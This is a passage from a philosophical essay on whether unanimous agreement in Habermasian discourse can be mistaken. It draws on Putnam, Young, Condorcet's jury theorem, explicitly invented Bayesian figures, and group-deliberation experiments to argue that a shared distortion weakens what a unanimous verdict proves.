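A defender of Habermas could say that the father and his friends are too insensitive to take part in an ideal discourse. Undistorted argument would then require undistorted values, so we would have to know whose values are sound before we could trust their agreement. But we call the father insensitive only because we already believe that his teasing is cruel, and the discussion was supposed to settle whether it is. If the defender instead does not require sound values, people can meet every condition for ideal discourse and still be wrong.

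Putnam offers Habermas and his colleague Karl-Otto Apel much the same choice. If discourse ethics is a definite set of rules for reasoning, we have no reason to believe that people who follow them will always reach the correct verdict. If it also requires participants to be ideally sensitive, imaginative and impartial, they will reach the correct verdict, but only because people who miss nothing relevant do not make mistakes. Putnam calls this second claim "purely 'grammatical'" because it tells us nothing new about what a correct verdict is. He wants Habermas to treat discourse ethics as a valuable part of ethics, not its foundation.

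For some distortions, the dilemma is less serious than it looks. We can investigate how people came by a value without first deciding how much it is worth, just as we can check a thermometer in boiling water without knowing a patient's temperature. So a defender could require that nobody's values depend on domination or false factual beliefs. This condition might be difficult to apply, but we would not have to answer the moral question first.

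It would not help much with the father. He may know everything about his son's behaviour that an outsider knows, and perhaps nobody gained by making him obtuse. According to Putnam, Habermas's *The Theory of Communicative Action* sometimes seems to require participants to have completed the equivalent of an ideal psychoanalysis. That might reveal a trace of sadism in the father. But even psychoanalysts do not claim to be perfect judges of people, and some people miss cruelty without having a hidden motive.

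### Whether the agreement was free

Young would agree with defenders who deny (4). She says that when unjust power has helped to form people's shared premises, we should not regard their agreement as a truly free consensus. In 1970 Habermas called this "systematically distorted communication", in which people seem to understand one another and agree while power affects the terms in which they think. Young finds it surprising and disappointing that he hardly mentions it in his later book on law and democracy, *Between Facts and Norms*.

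If Young is right, her examples show that an agreement can seem free to all the participants when it isn't, not that a free agreement can be wrong. This does not refute Habermas's theory, but it makes the theory much harder to apply, because participants cannot tell from their own discussion whether they have met its conditions. This conclusion assumes the wider of the two readings of "internal coercion", on which people are unfree if domination formed their values.

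A critic who makes this reply needs evidence of domination other than his dislike of the result. Otherwise he could call the twelve unfree until they voted against devotion. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* argues that to communicate as equals, people need shared concepts that reflect everyone's equal participation, as well as a fair exchange of reasons. To find such evidence, an investigator could ask who gave the village its idea of a good daughter, and whether women had as much influence over it as men.

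But suppose the investigator finds that, for generations, mothers and daughters argued about the idea as freely as fathers and sons, and they all came to put devotion first. They might still have given it too much weight. Nobody coerced them, so a defender of the theory who blames the mistake on a lack of freedom would have to count any serious mistake as a kind of unfreedom. That would protect the theory from counterexamples, but it would make the word "free" meaningless.

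### Agreement that survives every objection

For Habermas, any agreement that an actual group reaches on a moral question is provisional, because someone may later raise an objection that nobody had thought of. Only an agreement that could withstand all such objections would show that a norm is valid. Putnam dismisses critics who think Habermas expects an ideal discussion to take place one day and settle moral questions for good.

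Apel developed the most ambitious version of this idea. He applied to ethics the view of the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce that truth is what people would agree on if they went on inquiring indefinitely. Putnam illustrates Apel's position with a norm against "unchaste" behaviour, at a time when many people never use the word except ironically. According to Apel, the two sides should go on discussing which acts are unchaste and whether anyone should avoid them. On his view, if there is a true answer, the discussion must eventually reach it. If the widest possible community concludes that it cannot settle the matter, there was no true answer, and people should drop the concept.

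Putnam thinks this is wrong about facts. Things happened in Moses' life even if we can never find out what they were. Putnam defended a similar theory of truth for years before coming to regard it as an error. Ethics may seem different, because a duty that nobody could know about would hardly be a duty. But even if people can know their duties, they would not necessarily all come to agree on them. One neighbour might know that the father is cruel and never manage to persuade the others.

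The appeal to future objections has much to recommend it as advice. People have often discovered mistakes in their shared values because newcomers or outsiders pointed them out, and the premise about fossil fuel did come into dispute. But the advice is less useful to the twelve on the day they vote. They are satisfied with the norm, and knowing that somebody might object in fifty years does not help them identify which part of it to reconsider.

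"Every future objection" is also ambiguous. It could mean every objection that anyone will actually raise, but people may never think of the one that matters. Nearly all human beings could share some blind spots. We may all care too little, for instance, about harms that build up slowly or about animals that cannot complain. The phrase could instead mean every *good* objection. An agreement that survives all of those cannot be wrong, but only because no good objection to it is left. We would still need to know which objections are good and whether people had found them all.

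### Keeping values out of the test

Another reply is that critics expect the test to do something Habermas never designed it for. He holds that discourse shows whether norms bind everyone, not how a village should rank devotion. Molina González (2018), in *El valor en la ética del discurso*, lists another contrast Habermas draws between norms and values: norms that apply to the same people must not contradict one another, while values may compete for priority. On this view, if the twelve value devotion too highly, they are making an ethical mistake, in Habermas's sense, and this is not a fault in the test of norms.

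Putnam's main argument is against this separation. Many norms contain thick ethical concepts, such as "cruel", "kind" and "impertinent", which describe and evaluate at once. Nobody can replace "cruel" with a neutral description plus an expression of disapproval, because people have to share the evaluative outlook to see which acts the word covers. So if values hold only within a culture, so does the content of a norm such as "avoid cruelty". Everyone might accept the same sentence while disagreeing about the father, and there would be no correct answer to find. Putnam thinks they could then do little except follow the rule "Keep talking".

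Molina González points out that Putnam's argument about vocabulary doesn't apply to every norm. People can accept "do not steal" as long as they know what stealing is, without first agreeing about cruelty or kindness. He is right that Putnam overstates his case. The daughters' norm is another example, since it mentions only unmarried daughters, paid work and care. But a value can influence a verdict without appearing in the wording of the norm. The twelve relied on devotion when they decided which consequences were serious, and (U) itself requires participants to consider people's "value-orientations". So (2) still holds even where Putnam's argument fails.

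Habermas replied to Putnam at a conference in Munich a year after Putnam's lecture. Navia (2012), in *En torno a la polémica Habermas–Putnam sobre la validez racional*, explains that both reject the view that values are mere feelings. Habermas holds that a value has a limited kind of objectivity when members of a community recognise it and can give good reasons for it within their way of life. He thinks Putnam goes too far by treating value judgments as valid in almost the same way as factual ones, and so moves towards the kind of realism about values that both wanted to avoid.

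Part of the dispute between Putnam and Habermas concerns science. Putnam argues that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories, so anyone who accepts that science is objective should not dismiss values in general. Habermas answers that these values serve the search for truth, whereas values such as devotion do not. Navia expects Putnam to reply that "seeking the truth" is an empty aim until scientists have decided what makes a theory good. Even if Putnam is right, his argument shows only that *some* value judgments can be objective, not how to recognise a mistaken one.

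Habermas's answer makes it hard to criticise an error that a whole community shares. If a value gets its objectivity from the recognition and reasons of a community, devotion is about as objective in the village as any value can be. A villager may still argue that it no longer suits the kind of people they want to be. But if all the villagers find it entirely suitable, Habermas has no further standard for calling the value itself mistaken. He can criticise only the norms they derive from it, and they use the same value to assess those norms.

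In *Values versus Norms*, the sociologist Hans Joas (2001) agrees with Putnam that people can reasonably discuss their values, and with Habermas that norms restrict people while values attract them. This seems a sensible way to keep the distinction between norms and values, but it does not protect norms from bad values. If people can reason well or badly about what attracts them, they can carry their bad reasoning into a discussion of what to require of one another.

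### Acting on an agreement that may be wrong

Robertson (2001), in *Why Can't We Have It All?*, observes that Young judges deliberation mainly as a guide to citizens' actions, not as an ideal for criticising society. An ideal can be useful for criticism even if it gives poor advice. An activist who calls a welfare hearing unfair, for example, relies on some idea of a fair one. Young also supports both arguing and protesting. Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, quotes her conclusion that we should "affirm them both while recognizing the tension between them".

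*Deliberativist responses to activist challenges* (Talisse, 2005) defends a version of deliberative democracy against Young and challenges activism in return. Hegemonic ideas are a problem for activists too. If most people cannot see past the assumptions of their society, an activist needs some reason to think that he can. If he talks mainly to his comrades, they may all share a conviction that none of them has questioned, and he is less likely to hear an objection than someone who argues with opponents.

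*Deliberation Before the Revolution* (Fung, 2005) proposes rules, modeled on civil disobedience, for people who believe in deliberation but live in an unjust society. They should begin by assuming that others will argue in good faith, and try persuasion before anything else. They may then pressure those who refuse to deliberate, in proportion to the refusal, to get a fair discussion started. They should stay committed to deliberation as long as they have reason to believe that it works better than the alternatives.

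His main example is a dispute over wages at Harvard University. In 1999, the president appointed a committee of three administrators and five faculty members to study the pay of low-wage workers. It heard testimony from workers and students, and in 2000 it concluded that Harvard "meets and exceeds" its goal of fair and competitive compensation. In 2001, students and workers occupied the administrative offices for 21 days to demand at least $10.25 an hour. The university then set up a new committee of ten faculty members, four students, three union members and two administrators. It found that Harvard's wage and contracting practices for lower-paid workers fell short of its goal of being a good employer.

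Workers had spoken to the first committee, so letting them speak was evidently not enough to produce the second committee's verdict. Giving workers and students a share in the decision may have helped, but the sit-in had also attracted national attention and embarrassed the administration, so it is hard to say how much the change of members contributed. Because the protesters already knew what they objected to, the dispute is better evidence about how to get a fair hearing for a complaint than about how people come to have a complaint.

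Under Fung's rules, a critic of the twelve could do little except argue. He justifies pressure on the grounds that others are unwilling to deliberate, and the twelve are willing. In a similar case he imagines, parents and teachers at a school in a wealthy neighbourhood argue as equals and sincerely want what is best for the children. They will still make poor decisions and some children will suffer, but he thinks that people committed to deliberation should accept this and try to persuade the others. They should give up on deliberation there only if evidence shows that another way of running the school works better. So Fung accepts (6) and treats it as a drawback.

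He also concedes that cultural inequality may favour hegemonic ideas. To reduce the effects of inequality without first abolishing it, he recommends trained facilitators and good information for participants. These would help a shy daughter who had something to say, but would help less if she didn't, particularly if the facilitator came from the village and shared the other villagers' views about daughters.

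### What agreement has to do with rightness

According to premise (5), a reason can count against a norm even if no participant recognises it. Whether Habermas can accept this depends on how agreement is related to a norm's rightness. *What is a Validity Claim?* points out that he never precisely defined a validity claim and said only that rightness is analogous to truth. He examined the analogy in "Rightness versus Truth", which appears in *Truth and Justification* together with his reply to Putnam.

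Habermas once explained both truth and rightness by what people would accept under ideal conditions. Critics including Albrecht Wellmer and Cristina Lafont persuaded him to give up this account of truth, because even the best-justified belief about the world may turn out to be false, but he kept it for rightness. Putnam also gave up such an account of truth, but he thinks an ideal discussion can reach the wrong conclusion about cruelty too.

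Habermas treats moral norms differently from factual claims because he does not think discourse ethics can describe the validity of norms in realist terms. But participants still cannot make just any norm valid by agreeing to it. Navia explains that the idea of a fully inclusive community limits them in roughly the way the objective world limits people who make factual claims. Participants must be able to justify the norm to everyone, including people who have not yet joined the community.

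The objection is strongest against the constitutive reading, on which an ideal group cannot be wrong. If a discussion includes everyone and breaks no rule, but all the participants are as obtuse as the father, a defender of this reading could accept that the teasing would be permissible. That is hard to believe, because the teasing seems wrong for what it does to the child, who would suffer just as much if everyone approved. The defender could instead say that the discussion was not ideal, but would then have to explain what it lacked without assuming that the teasing is wrong, which brings back the dilemma.

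His position is easier to defend in the daughters' case. If every daughter had tried other ways of living, understood exactly what she would lose, and still thought it right to stay at home, many people would hesitate to tell her that she was mistaken. The constitutive reading is most plausible when a norm concerns only what people want from one another and those it burdens can speak for themselves.

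Lafont proposes an alternative that does not require strange moral objects. On her view, a norm is right if it really is equally in everyone's interest, and people use discourse to find out whether it is. This is a version of the evidential reading, and it makes the first meeting of the twelve easy to describe. They believed that the norm served the daughters' interests as much as everyone else's, and they may have been wrong. But critics will ask what makes something in a daughter's interests. Lafont cannot answer that it is what the daughter would accept after an ideal discussion, because that would return her to the constitutive reading.

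Wellmer has a simpler reason to doubt that agreement can make a norm right. When people agree on a norm rationally, each of them is convinced by the reasons for it, and their agreement is not an additional reason. Good reasons would justify the norm without the agreement, and agreement does not improve reasons that only look good because of a shared value. Habermas can answer that nobody can tell alone whether reasons are good, so each person needs the others to test them. This is true, and it explains why agreement matters as evidence that a norm is right, but not why agreement would make it right.

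The strongly collective version of the constitutive reading is the worst one for a dissenter. It relies on the single joint judgment that McMahon finds in Habermas and rejects. McMahon's argument implies that, on this version, a dissenter could never be right against the group. Imagine a daughter who thinks that all the children should share the nursing, while the other eleven disagree. She can prevent the group from agreeing on the old norm by refusing to accept it. But she cannot be right that the children ought to share the work, because the group has not judged that they ought to. If the others come to agree with her ten years later, they can say that she is right now, but not that she was right all along.

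A defender could reply that she was right about what an *ideal* group would have judged. This reply works only if one person can have good grounds for a moral judgment before the group reaches it. The strongly collective version rules this out, so the defender would have to let each person judge the norm separately, which many readers think (U) requires anyway.

The objection does less damage to the evidential reading, on which agreement can be mistaken. If the twelve all say yes because they share a value, their agreement may be much weaker evidence than twelve separate judgments. It may still count for something, since the value may be sound and a person who holds it may still notice when a norm is too demanding. The evidential reading also allows that the lone daughter may have been right before anyone agreed with her. She may equally have been wrong, and we can't tell which from the fact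 that she stood alone.

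## Weighing what a unanimous verdict proves

On the evidential reading, the agreement of the twelve is a sign that their norm is valid, and this sign gets stronger as more people agree if they judge separately. One villager could easily misjudge a norm, but it seems unlikely that twelve separate judges would all make the same mistake, and less likely still that a hundred would. If they don't judge separately, it can be a serious mistake to treat wider agreement as stronger evidence.

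### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a result that still underlies many arguments for trusting large groups. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). A group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and the majority wins. Condorcet makes two assumptions about the members:

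- Competence: each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and all are equally likely to be right.
- Independence: learning that one member is right tells us nothing about whether another is.

It follows that, leaving aside ties, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct decision, and that the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven, and 98% in a group of 101. This is because the share of correct votes settles near 60% as the group grows, which is enough for a majority.

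The theorem applies only if one option is correct regardless of who votes and how. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this does not require moral realism, since people could have constructed the standard of correctness themselves, as long as they did so before the vote. Someone who thinks that *ideal* agreement makes a norm right could perhaps also use the theorem, by treating an actual village's verdict as evidence of what an ideal group would accept. But the theorem would not apply if the village's own vote made the norm right, because there would be no independent answer for the vote to be evidence of.

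### Common causes

Suppose the twelve vote by secret ballot without discussing the norm first, so that no vote influences any other. Dietrich and Spiekermann call it a tempting mistake to conclude that the votes are therefore independent in Condorcet's sense. Two strangers who read the same misprinted timetable will miss the same train, although neither affects the other. Voters likewise share evidence, such as one witness's testimony, as well as languages, concepts and hypotheses. Even the heat of the room may impair everyone's judgment.

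The twelve villagers share a devotion to family. If we learn that one of them was wrong about the daughters, we should expect the others to be wrong too, because her mistake probably came from something they have in common. A secret ballot protects a villager from her neighbours' influence when she votes, but not from the influence of the value they all grew up with.

We could try to restore independence by taking the common causes into account. If we consider only villagers who put devotion first, we already know the value they share, so we learn little more from one villager's vote about how her neighbour will vote. The remaining influences, such as how tired each of them is or how carefully each one thinks, may well be independent. But these villagers' competence is now doubtful. People can be right about most moral questions and still be wrong about most of those on which a shared value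 misleads them. If each devoted villager has only a 30% chance of judging a norm about daughters correctly, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as a tension between the assumptions of independence and competence, which are hardly ever justified together. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed nearly everything that voters share, but competence is plausible only if we hold fixed very little, so that the cases in which people are misled are averaged with the many in which they are not.

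Their own theorem therefore makes a weaker assumption. Votes are still independent given their common causes, but circumstances need only favour the truth at least as often, and as strongly, as they mislead. Larger groups still do better, but they no longer approach certainty. As a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that circumstances are favourable, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. Suppose what people share helps them with 70% of questions, misleads them on 20%, and makes no difference to the remaining 10%. Then even an enormous electorate would be right only 75% of the time.

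There may be an exception when every member has a separate source of evidence, as when many doctors each run their own test for the same virus. People judging a norm have something similar, because each has lived a different life. A daughter knows things about her own working days that nobody else does. But she interprets them with concepts she shares with her neighbours, so her evidence is less separate than a doctor's test.

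### When more agreement means less confidence

A unanimous verdict from a large group, unlike a majority verdict, gives us reason to wonder whether its members judged independently. If each of a hundred people independently has an 80% chance of being right, we should expect about eighty of them to be right. The chance that all hundred would be right is about two in ten billion.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculate how soon this doubt should set in. They imagine a Roman pot, dug up in Britain, that may have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory repeatedly tests the clay for a trace element found in British clay, using a test that is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots, half from each country, had the element added by their makers, and these pots test positive 90% of the time. The first few positive results make it more likely that the pot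 is British. After five in a row, further positive results make it *less* likely, and the probability eventually falls back to 50%. By then the pot almost certainly contains the added element, so the results are no evidence of where it was made.

The same happens with witnesses at a police line-up. In an experiment with simulated crimes, 52% of witnesses picked out the culprit when he was present, and Gunn and colleagues estimate from it that about 13% would pick an innocent suspect. They suppose that the police conduct 1% of line-ups so badly that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty, perhaps because no one else fits the description. On these figures, confidence in his guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%, however many agree. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than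 three.

Gunn and colleagues find an ancient precedent in Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if every judge condemned him. They take the rule to mean that if no judge dissented, there must be undiscovered evidence for the defence. In their model, the rule would have prevented many false convictions. They admit that their model's curves are unlikely to be exactly right, since judges who talk to one another do not reach independent verdicts.

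### An illustration with invented numbers

We can apply the same reasoning to a moral norm, using figures invented for illustration. Before anyone votes, the norm is as likely to be valid as invalid. With probability 0.05, the group shares a distortion that makes every member accept the norm whether or not it is valid. Otherwise, each member independently accepts a valid norm with probability 0.8 and an invalid one with probability 0.2.

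If *n* people vote, the probability that all of them accept the norm is:

- V = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ if the norm is valid;
- I = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ if the norm is invalid.

Since we started from even odds, the probability that a unanimously accepted norm is valid is V ÷ (V + I). For three people, V is about 0.536 and I about 0.058, which gives 0.90.

| People who all accept the norm | V | I | Probability that the norm is valid |
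|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.240 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.058 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.361 | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.50 |

The probability that the norm is valid rises until three people have accepted it and falls afterwards. A large undistorted group rarely agrees unanimously, even about a valid norm, whereas a distorted group always does, so each additional "yes" makes it more likely that the group is distorted. The probability of distortion starts at 5% and rises to about 17% after three people have accepted the norm and about 60% after twelve. When a hundred people agree, we can be almost sure that they share a distortion, and the norm is about as likely to be valid as it was before anyone agreed.

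If a shared distortion were impossible, twelve acceptances would favour the norm by more than sixteen million to one. We gave such a distortion one chance in twenty, and that alone lowers the probability that the norm is valid to 0.70.

In this model, a single refusal also makes the other votes much more convincing, because a distorted group never produces one. If eleven people accept the norm and one refuses, the group isn't distorted, and the odds are about a million to one that the norm is valid. But the assumption that a distorted group never produces a refusal is too simple. If each member of a distorted group instead accepts the norm with probability 0.95, the probability that the norm is valid is about 0.77 after twelve acceptances and about 0.93 after eleven acceptances and one refusal. The difference is smaller, but the divided vote is still better evidence for the norm than the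 unanimous one.

That conclusion makes sense if the lone dissenter just made a mistake, since her mistake shows that people were judging for themselves. But if a daughter refused because she had noticed a serious loss that the other eleven could not see, her refusal would be a reason to suspect them of sharing a distortion. We would have to listen to her reasons to distinguish these cases, and the model includes only the votes.

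### Allowing for discussion

Habermas's participants discuss the norm and aim to agree, rather than voting separately. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe deliberation as sharing sources, where each member tells the others the evidence and ideas behind her view. Everyone then judges from a wider range of considerations, but the members also become more alike, and after a perfect exchange they would all judge from the same material. If twelve people accept a norm after such a discussion, their agreement is closer to one well-informed judgment than to twelve separate ones.

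This removes the paradox about numbers, because agreement is no longer surprising among people who have talked until they agree. It also means that we should assess the group as a whole. Suppose that an undistorted group reaches unanimous acceptance with probability 0.9 if the norm is valid and 0.01 if it is invalid. Those are generous figures for any discussion. If there is again a 0.05 chance of a shared distortion, then:

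- V = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905
- I = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The probability that a unanimously accepted norm is valid is then about 0.94. If the chance of a shared distortion is 0.30, then V is 0.93 and I is 0.307, so the probability falls to about 0.75.

An observer might reasonably start from 0.05 if they know only that some group agreed. They have reason to start much higher if they also know that all the members rank family devotion above everything else and were discussing a daughter's duty to her family.

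### A limit on what agreement can prove

The likelihood ratio, V ÷ I, measures how strongly unanimity supports the norm's validity. V is a probability, so it is at most 1. If *d* is the chance of a shared distortion, then I is at least *d*, because a distorted group accepts an invalid norm every time. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 ÷ *d*.

If *d* is 0.05, unanimity favours the norm by at most 20 to 1, which would raise an even chance that the norm is valid to about 0.95. If *d* is 0.30, the limit is about 3.3 to 1, which would raise an even chance to about 0.77. Raising an even chance above 0.99 would require *d* to be about 0.01 or lower.

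The limit holds however well people argue. With *d* at 0.30, a discussion so good that an undistorted group would always accept a valid norm and never an invalid one would raise the probability that a unanimously accepted norm is valid only from 0.75 to 0.77. Reducing *d* to 0.05 without improving the discussion would raise it to 0.94. If a meeting already had a perfect score on the Discourse Quality Index, evidence that its members were not all making the same mistake would therefore strengthen its verdict much more than a better chair would.

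What we believed before the vote also matters. With *d* at 0.30, the likelihood ratio in the example is about 3. Someone who gave the norm a 0.20 probability of being valid should raise that to about 0.43 after a unanimous vote, and would still think the norm more likely to be invalid. Two observers could therefore agree on how strongly the vote supports the norm and disagree about whether the norm is valid.

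All of this depends on assumptions that may fail. In the model, a distortion makes people accept any norm, but a real one affects some norms and not others. Devotion might lead the twelve to accept too many duties for daughters without affecting how they judge a norm about weights and measures. So *d* has to be the chance of a distortion that affects how people judge the norm in question.

The model also assumes that a distortion is equally likely whether or not the norm is valid. This is doubtful if the distorted value led people to propose the norm, since distortions would then be more common among invalid norms. The limit on the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by the chance of distortion *given that the norm is invalid*, which could be much lower. Distortions could also be more common among valid norms. Gunn and colleagues note that if 80% of pots with the added element were British,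 a long run of positive tests would bring the probability that a pot is British to 80% instead of 50%. Similarly, if most norms that people accept out of unexamined habit are sound, then even an obviously habitual agreement is some evidence for a norm.

Finally, the model assumes that distorted people cannot tell valid norms from invalid ones at all. Gunn and colleagues explain that if the test for the pot still worked slightly despite the added element, confidence would fall for a while and then rise again as the results accumulated. The villagers' devotion may likewise make them lenient without completely destroying their judgment, so that a few more of them would object to a terrible norm than to a good one. A very large number of separate judgments could then be convincing again. Twelve people who have just spent an evening persuading one another provide too few judgments, and those judgments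 are not separate.

Nobody has measured *d* for any moral norm. Experiments on real groups provide some evidence about the other figures in the model, such as how often a group agrees on a wrong answer after discussion.

### What groups do with information they don't all have

Experimenters cannot look up whether a moral norm is valid, but they can invent a problem with a known solution. The American psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced such a problem in 1985, now called a hidden profile. The experimenters distribute information so that the facts everybody knows favour a worse option, while facts each known to only one member would favour a better one if the group combined them.

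*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges who have to choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good points and six bad ones, so A is clearly better. But all three judges know all of A's bad points and all of B's good ones, while the experimenters divide the remaining facts among them:

| | What each judge knows | What the three know together |
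|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2 good points, 3 bad | 6 good points, 3 bad |
| Candidate B | 3 good points, 2 bad | 3 good points, 6 bad |

If the judges voted immediately, they would unanimously choose B. Nobody would be lying or afraid, and each would have good reasons. Condorcet's theorem would not apply, because their errors would have a common cause, the facts they share.

Discussion ought to solve the problem. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a similar case in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. They all know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows one piece of exonerating evidence that the others don't. Any method that only adds up their votes will produce a conviction, even if it gives more weight to confident voters. If they talk, they may discover that they have three reasons to acquit and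 only two to convict.

In practice groups seldom manage this. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when every member had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer, but they spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knew and did not necessarily decide better.

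Part of the explanation is that people are more likely to mention and repeat facts that the whole group already knows. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, which also draws on the meta-analysis, adds that groups tend to keep the option most members preferred before the discussion, a tendency it calls "group confirmation bias". A member who hears her own opinion from everyone else has little reason to bring up a detail that counts against it.

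*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment that gave all group members the same preferences about what makes an option good, so that they would share the same aims, and financial incentives, so that they would care about the result. The groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

The village may also have a hidden profile. All twelve know how much the parents need care and how highly everyone thinks of devotion. But each of the two daughters who stop at the joiner's workshop knows only that she herself does, so neither mentions it and nobody notices a pattern. If so, the discussion at the first meeting failed in much the same way as the judges' discussion of the candidates.

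But the judges already know that a candidate's good points are reasons to hire him, so they only have to assemble them. The daughters would also have to recognise that a wish for work is a reason against the norm, which nobody in the village had told them. Sharing information can correct a mistake only if people can see what the information is a reason for or against. The experiments also have a correct answer because the experimenters gave candidate A more good points. They show how well groups use information, but not how often groups reach true moral judgments.

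They do suggest that 0.01 was too low for the chance that an undistorted group would unanimously accept an invalid norm. If that chance is 0.20, because participants often leave the decisive facts unspoken, and *d* is 0.05, the probability that a unanimously accepted norm is valid falls from 0.94 to 0.79.

### Like-minded groups

Discussion may also change people's opinions in ways that have little to do with information. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in separate groups. The main effect was that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

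*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, a working paper by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, adds that after discussion the members of each group agreed with one another more, while the two cities moved further apart, toward opposite sides. If there is a correct position on civil unions, at least one city moved away from it as its members became more united. The study doesn't show which one, because it measured what people thought before and after talking and had no independent measure of which position was correct.

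The study was small, with 63 people in two cities, and its groups were like-minded by design. That makes it a better guide to the twelve than to a national assembly. It also gives a reason not to treat greater unity after a discussion as evidence that the better argument persuaded the group.

### Deliberative Polls

Mixed groups behave differently, at least under favourable conditions. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers invite a random sample of the public and randomly assign participants to small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues with a moderator who intervenes lightly, and question a panel of experts. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after.

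Political scientists have analysed 21 of these polls, most of them in the United States and Britain, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. The polls covered 139 policy issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. The researchers placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three changes that critics of deliberation fear:

- Homogenization, in which the opinions within a group become more alike. This happened in about 60% of the combinations, but the average effect was tiny. In a group of twenty, two people who each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle would have had a slightly larger one.
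- Polarization, in which a group's average opinion becomes more extreme. This happened in about 45%, so groups moved towards the middle more often than away from it.
- Domination, in which a group moves towards the initial opinion of its more advantaged members. Whether the researchers compared people by sex, education, income or all three together, this happened slightly less than half the time.

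Individual participants changed their opinions by about a fifth of the scale on average, although many of these changes cancelled each other out.

These results are good evidence that discussion doesn't inevitably make people more extreme or push them towards the views of the advantaged, but they apply less directly to Habermas's test. Organisers of a Deliberative Poll do not ask participants to reach a decision, and they discourage shows of hands. The researchers think this is one reason the groups did not become more uniform, since people who have to agree will try to. Participants in a discourse do have to agree, so they lack one of the protections that may have made the polls work.

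The researchers interpret the results as a sign that participants moved closer to the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and time to think, though they grant that nobody knows what those opinions are. The questionnaires record changes in opinion, so they don't detect a value that all participants hold both before and after the poll. A random sample helps by including the country's disagreements, but it is unlikely to include anyone who questions a value that almost everyone in the country accepts. If the whole country ranked family devotion as the twelve do, a perfectly run poll on the duties of daughters might find no homogenization, because the participants would have agreed before they arrived.

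## Looking for a distortion that every participant shares

Someone who suspects that all the villagers share a distortion has to look beyond the record of their meeting. The evidence he finds will rarely prove the norm valid or invalid, but it can change how strongly their unanimous vote supports it. The history of the value is a sensible place to start, because people can often investigate it without first agreeing about what is right.

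### Psychoanalysis as a model

A value's history is hard to uncover if people hide part of it from themselves. At the end of the 1960s Habermas turned to psychoanalysis for a model of how a critic might uncover this history, which he presented in *On systematically distorted communication* (1970). People usually discover a misunderstanding when somebody is puzzled and asks a question, but in a systematically distorted conversation, whatever confuses people also keeps them from noticing that they are confused.

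A patient may arrive late whenever he is due to talk about his father, and sincerely blame the trams. The analyst can't simply ask him what the lateness means, because he doesn't know. She compares his behaviour in everyday life, his behaviour towards her, and a conflict from his childhood. If all three show the same pattern, she may suggest that he is repeating a conflict he once found too painful to put into words. Habermas calls this "scenic understanding". *On systematically distorted communication* explains that it takes more than a native speaker's grasp of the language, because the analyst also relies on a theory of how such disturbances arise. Micaloni, in *Bisogni repressi e deformazione del testo pubblico*, describes the treatment as a repair of damaged symbols, after which the patient can tell his own story without censoring it.

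A critic could listen to the village in a similar way. Perhaps any talk of a daughter's wages ends in a joke, or someone changes the subject by quoting a proverb about a mother's hands. Such evasions would count against the agreement if they occurred in many families, if they always protected the high rank of devotion, and if the villagers recognised, once someone pointed it out, that they had been avoiding something. Without the last condition the method is dangerous, because a critic who treats every contented daughter as a symptom of distortion can never discover that she is wrong. The same is true of an analyst who treats every denial as further proof of repression.

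Gadamer accepted that analysts help their patients, but doubted that anyone could treat a society this way. A patient is suffering, asks for help, and grants the analyst some authority for that purpose. Members of a society haven't asked for help, and none of them has an analyst's authority over the others. If an analyst explains the other players' hidden motives during a card game, she spoils the game and they stop inviting her. Outside the consulting room she has no special authority, and somebody else might want to interpret her own place in society. Gadamer asked when a person may look for hidden motives behind what others say about themselves and when he has to take them at their word, and he thought Habermas had no answer. A critic who never took anyone at their word would end up wanting to dissolve all authority, which Gadamer considered an anarchist's utopia.

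Habermas conceded part of this. In *Theory and Practice* he wrote that "in a process of enlightenment there can only be participants". A critic may propose an interpretation, but the people it concerns must be able to reject it. This removes the analyst's special authority but brings back the original difficulty, because the twelve would judge the interpretation by the value it calls into question. Gross argues in *Systematically Distorted Communication* that critics can still succeed if they use every means of persuasion that rhetoric offers as well as strict argument. The twelve might listen more readily to a story about a great-aunt who wanted to be a midwife than to a theory about their upbringing. But a touching story can also make a false interpretation convincing, so someone should check that the story is true.

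### Telling people where their beliefs came from

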